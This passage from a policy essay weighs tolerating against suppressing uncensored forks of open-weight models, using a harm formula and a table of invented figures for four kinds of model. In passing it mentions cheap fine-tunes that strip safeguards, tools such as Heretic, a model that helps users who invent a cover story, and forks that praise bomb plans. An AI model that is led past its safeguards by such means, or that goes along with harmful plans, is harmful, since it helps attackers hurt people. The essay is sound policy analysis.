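Events in 2026 support part of this. OpenAI had models with reduced refusals that its customers could not use. Governments can also cut off access to hosted models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody could have switched off an open model already on people's own machines.

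The large AI companies' commercial interest in restricting open models also makes their warnings harder to trust. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, raises this conflict in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, but thinks many of the warnings are sincere.

Still, an uncensored model on a laptop does little to balance the power of a company with a far more capable model and the data centres to run millions of copies. It does give its owner some power over other people, including those less powerful than the owner. Weidmann's argument is a better case against companies alone deciding what models refuse than against anyone deciding it.

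Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies the argument internationally. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For many other countries, a small open model that they can adapt themselves is the most realistic alternative to depending on a foreign company.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, compares three policies. If governments restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, he expects users to move to unofficial copies and foreign providers, where nobody can observe them. If governments also offer monitored cloud services and subsidies, he expects more users to stay where oversight is possible. He prefers the third policy, which leaves the weights open and puts the controls in the chips.

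Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. These figures show that people break rules, but not how many more people would have had the chips or used the tools without the rules, so they can't establish that restriction failed to reduce use. Gomes says only that displacement may offset the gains, and accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in extreme cases.

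Gomes prefers chips that would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size and report regularly to an authority. These controls would miss small fine-tunes. He cites research that defeated a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20, and a run that small would fall far below any practical threshold. Existing chips would also go on working without the controls for years. Gomes warns that governments could use the controls to shut down computing they dislike, and proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown order.

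### Objections to tolerance

Easy access attracts people who would never have looked for a hidden copy. Many are only curious, but some may be lonely or angry, and a model that never refuses can encourage them. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some modified models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social connections. Such a person might not join a private forum or wait days for a torrent, so even a ban that some people evade could protect them and their potential victims.

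Labelling a modified model can attract more people to it. Visitors to a page marked "uncensored" learn that the model will do what others refuse, and they can see from download counts which one other people prefer. A responsible host might add warnings, but people can still find the fork through the host's search engine, and the host's reputation still lends it credibility. When Hugging Face removed the fork advertised for "offensive cyber", it at least stopped providing free advertising for that use.

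Tolerance mostly benefits different people from those it harms. Users get a model that refuses fewer requests, hosts get traffic, and researchers get something to study. A woman whose colleague makes fake nudes of her gets none of these benefits, and it doesn't help her that researchers can see the adapter he used.

Someone harmed by a modified model may have nobody to claim compensation from. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes anyone who substantially modifies it responsible as a manufacturer. But, as Gomes notes, it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist's fork could often fall under that exemption, and the hobbyist may be anonymous or unable to pay.

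One disaster could outweigh years of ordinary benefits. Suppose that tolerating a certain kind of model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000. That averages 10 deaths a year, which some people might accept in return for better medical research or security. If the true increase is 1 in 100, the average is 1,000 deaths a year. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, and a government that guesses wrong can't withdraw the model.

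Supporters of tolerance can correctly reply that suppression is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance, but this doesn't show that tolerance is safe. Both sides need to know how much harm suppression prevents and how much worse it makes the harm it doesn't prevent.

### Comparing the harms

Let $H$ be the harm that a kind of fork would cause if hosts and governments tolerated it. Suppression deters some users, which prevents a share $d$ of the harm. The remaining users hide, and concealment multiplies the harm they do by a factor $v$. The harm under suppression is therefore

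$$(1-d) \times v \times H$$

Suppression reduces total harm only if $(1-d) \times v$ is below 1, where $d$ is the share of harm it prevents and $v$ is the factor by which concealment multiplies the remaining harm. Suppose $v$ is 1.5. If suppression prevents 60 per cent of the harm, the result is $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$, so total harm falls by 40 per cent. If it prevents only 20 per cent, the result is $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, so total harm rises by 20 per cent. At this value of $v$, suppression must prevent more than one-third of the harm to reduce the total.

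Concealment could increase harm because users of hidden copies don't see warnings or security updates, researchers don't notice new kinds of misuse, and the police have fewer leads. But $v$ could also be below 1. Hidden copies may be older, slower or infected with malware, and isolated users can't easily share advice.

Analysts can also easily overestimate $d$ by counting users. Suppose that 90 casual users each cause 1 unit of harm and 10 determined users each cause 36, for a total of 450. Suppression deters 60 casual users and none of the determined ones. Those 60 made up 60 per cent of users but caused only about 13 per cent of the harm. With $v$ at 1.5, total harm rises by 30 per cent, even though a chart of downloads would suggest that suppression had worked.

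Suppression also costs something to people who used the forks well. If $L$ is the value of those lost benefits, suppression is worthwhile only if

$$(1-d) \times v \times H + L < H$$

In the example where harm falls by 40 per cent, lost benefits worth more than 40 per cent of the original harm would outweigh the gain. The resources spent on enforcement and the harm from mistaken removals add to those losses.

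Nobody appears to have measured any of these four quantities for any kind of fork. Researchers have counted copies of the models that Civitai deleted, but not the pictures people made with those copies. The best figures from other fields concern use, such as the temporary fall of 20 to 40 per cent in denial-of-service attacks after police seized the sites selling them. $H$ and $L$ would be hard to compare even if someone measured them, because one may involve abuse and the other convenience.

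The quantities also affect one another. Harsher penalties probably raise $d$ by deterring some people, but they also give the rest more reason to hide, which may raise $v$.

### Four kinds of model

The table applies the comparison to four kinds of model, using invented numbers. The harm under tolerance is 100 in each row, though one unit represents far more harm for some models than for others.

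| Kind of model | $d$ | $v$ | Harm under suppression | Lost benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse image-generators | 0.3 | 1.1 | 77 | 0 | 77 |
| General uncensored chat models | 0.2 | 1.2 | 96 | 15 | 111 |
| Highly capable hacking model, already public | 0.2 | 1.2 | 96 | 30 | 126 |
| Highly capable biology model, withheld before release | 0.7 | 1.0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Suppression does better where the total is below 100. Different guesses could reverse the result in some rows, but the reasons for the guesses are more informative than the numbers.

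Child sexual abuse image generators are the easiest case for a ban. They have almost no legitimate use apart from testing and police work, which a narrow exemption can cover, so $L$ is close to zero. Their users already have to hide because the images are usually illegal. A ban therefore adds little concealment, and even a small deterrent effect justifies it. Many people would also support a ban without weighing these effects, because it is wrong to supply a tool made for abusing children.

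A model's size is a poor guide to this danger. NTIA pointed out that people make such images with open models well below 10 billion weights, the size at which its report began to count a model as a potential security risk. A rule aimed only at the largest models would miss these smaller models.

People use general uncensored chat models for fiction, legal work and security research as well as for fraud. Suppressing these models probably prevents little of the harm, because anyone with Heretic can make another fork and ordinary models already answer many harmful requests. If suppression reduces harm by only 4 per cent, even a modest loss of benefits would outweigh the reduction. Tolerating these models with labels seems better, although good evidence that they draw casual users into violence would weaken the case for tolerance.

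Policy for highly capable models is harder to set because it depends on the subject and on whether the model has been released. In hacking, defenders lose a lot without access to these models, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. Suppressing forks of a public model also does little to stop attackers if the original will help those who invent a cover story, as GLM-5.3 often did. Before release, a developer could still keep the weights private and offer the model to vetted defenders.

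Fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and those who do mostly work for institutions that a hosted service could check. Withholding such a model, or leaving the dangerous material out of its training data, might therefore prevent a lot of harm with fairly little loss to legitimate users. The 0.7 in the table is based on the assumption that nobody else releases an equally capable model. If a foreign company did so the following month, $d$ would fall towards zero.

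A larger $H$ makes it worse to suppress a model wrongly as well as to tolerate one wrongly, so the possibility of a disaster does not always favour suppression. If $d$ is 0.1 and $v$ is 1.2, suppression leaves 108 per cent of the original harm, and the extra 8 per cent matters far more for a pandemic than for a rude chatbot. High stakes are a strong reason to act before release, when action is most effective, but a weaker reason for a late crackdown that mainly drives the most dangerous users into hiding.

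### Mixed regimes

A host could apply different policies to different forks. It could delete infected files and models that generate abuse images, label uncensored chat models, and ask for proof of identity before anyone downloads a fork with unusual hacking ability. Ordinary forks, including the Welsh technician's, would need only an accurate description.

Governments could concentrate on original models before release. NTIA describes staged release, in which a developer first offers a model as a hosted service and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. While the model is hosted, defenders can use it to find and fix the flaws that attackers would later look for. The delay helps only if defenders get early access and act on what they find.

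Vetted access fits well with conditional tolerance of modified models. A hospital or security company could use a less restricted hosted model for daily work and keep an older open model for emergencies or confidential data. This resembles Gomes's middle option of restriction with a supervised alternative. Vetted access would keep many honest users away from hidden copies, though smaller organisations and independent researchers could have trouble getting approved.

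A government that chooses to monitor should also say in advance what would make it act. For example, it might restrict further releases if an open model enabled untrained people to complete a realistic test of a biological attack. Without such a trigger, officials can keep collecting evidence indefinitely, and companies don't know what to expect.

In the United States, a system for licensing the release of model weights would need safeguards for free expression. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues for including them even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. When officials license speech, American courts generally require quick decisions and prompt review by a judge.

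The main weakness of a mixed regime is that somebody has to sort the models into categories. An uncensored GLM-5.3 is both a general chat model and an unusually capable hacking tool, and a small adapter can turn a harmless image generator into an illegal one. The categories will also shift as small models improve, because a fork that needs a data centre today may run on a laptop in a few years. Thousands of people may by then have copies at home, in which case a host's identification checks would do little to restrict access.
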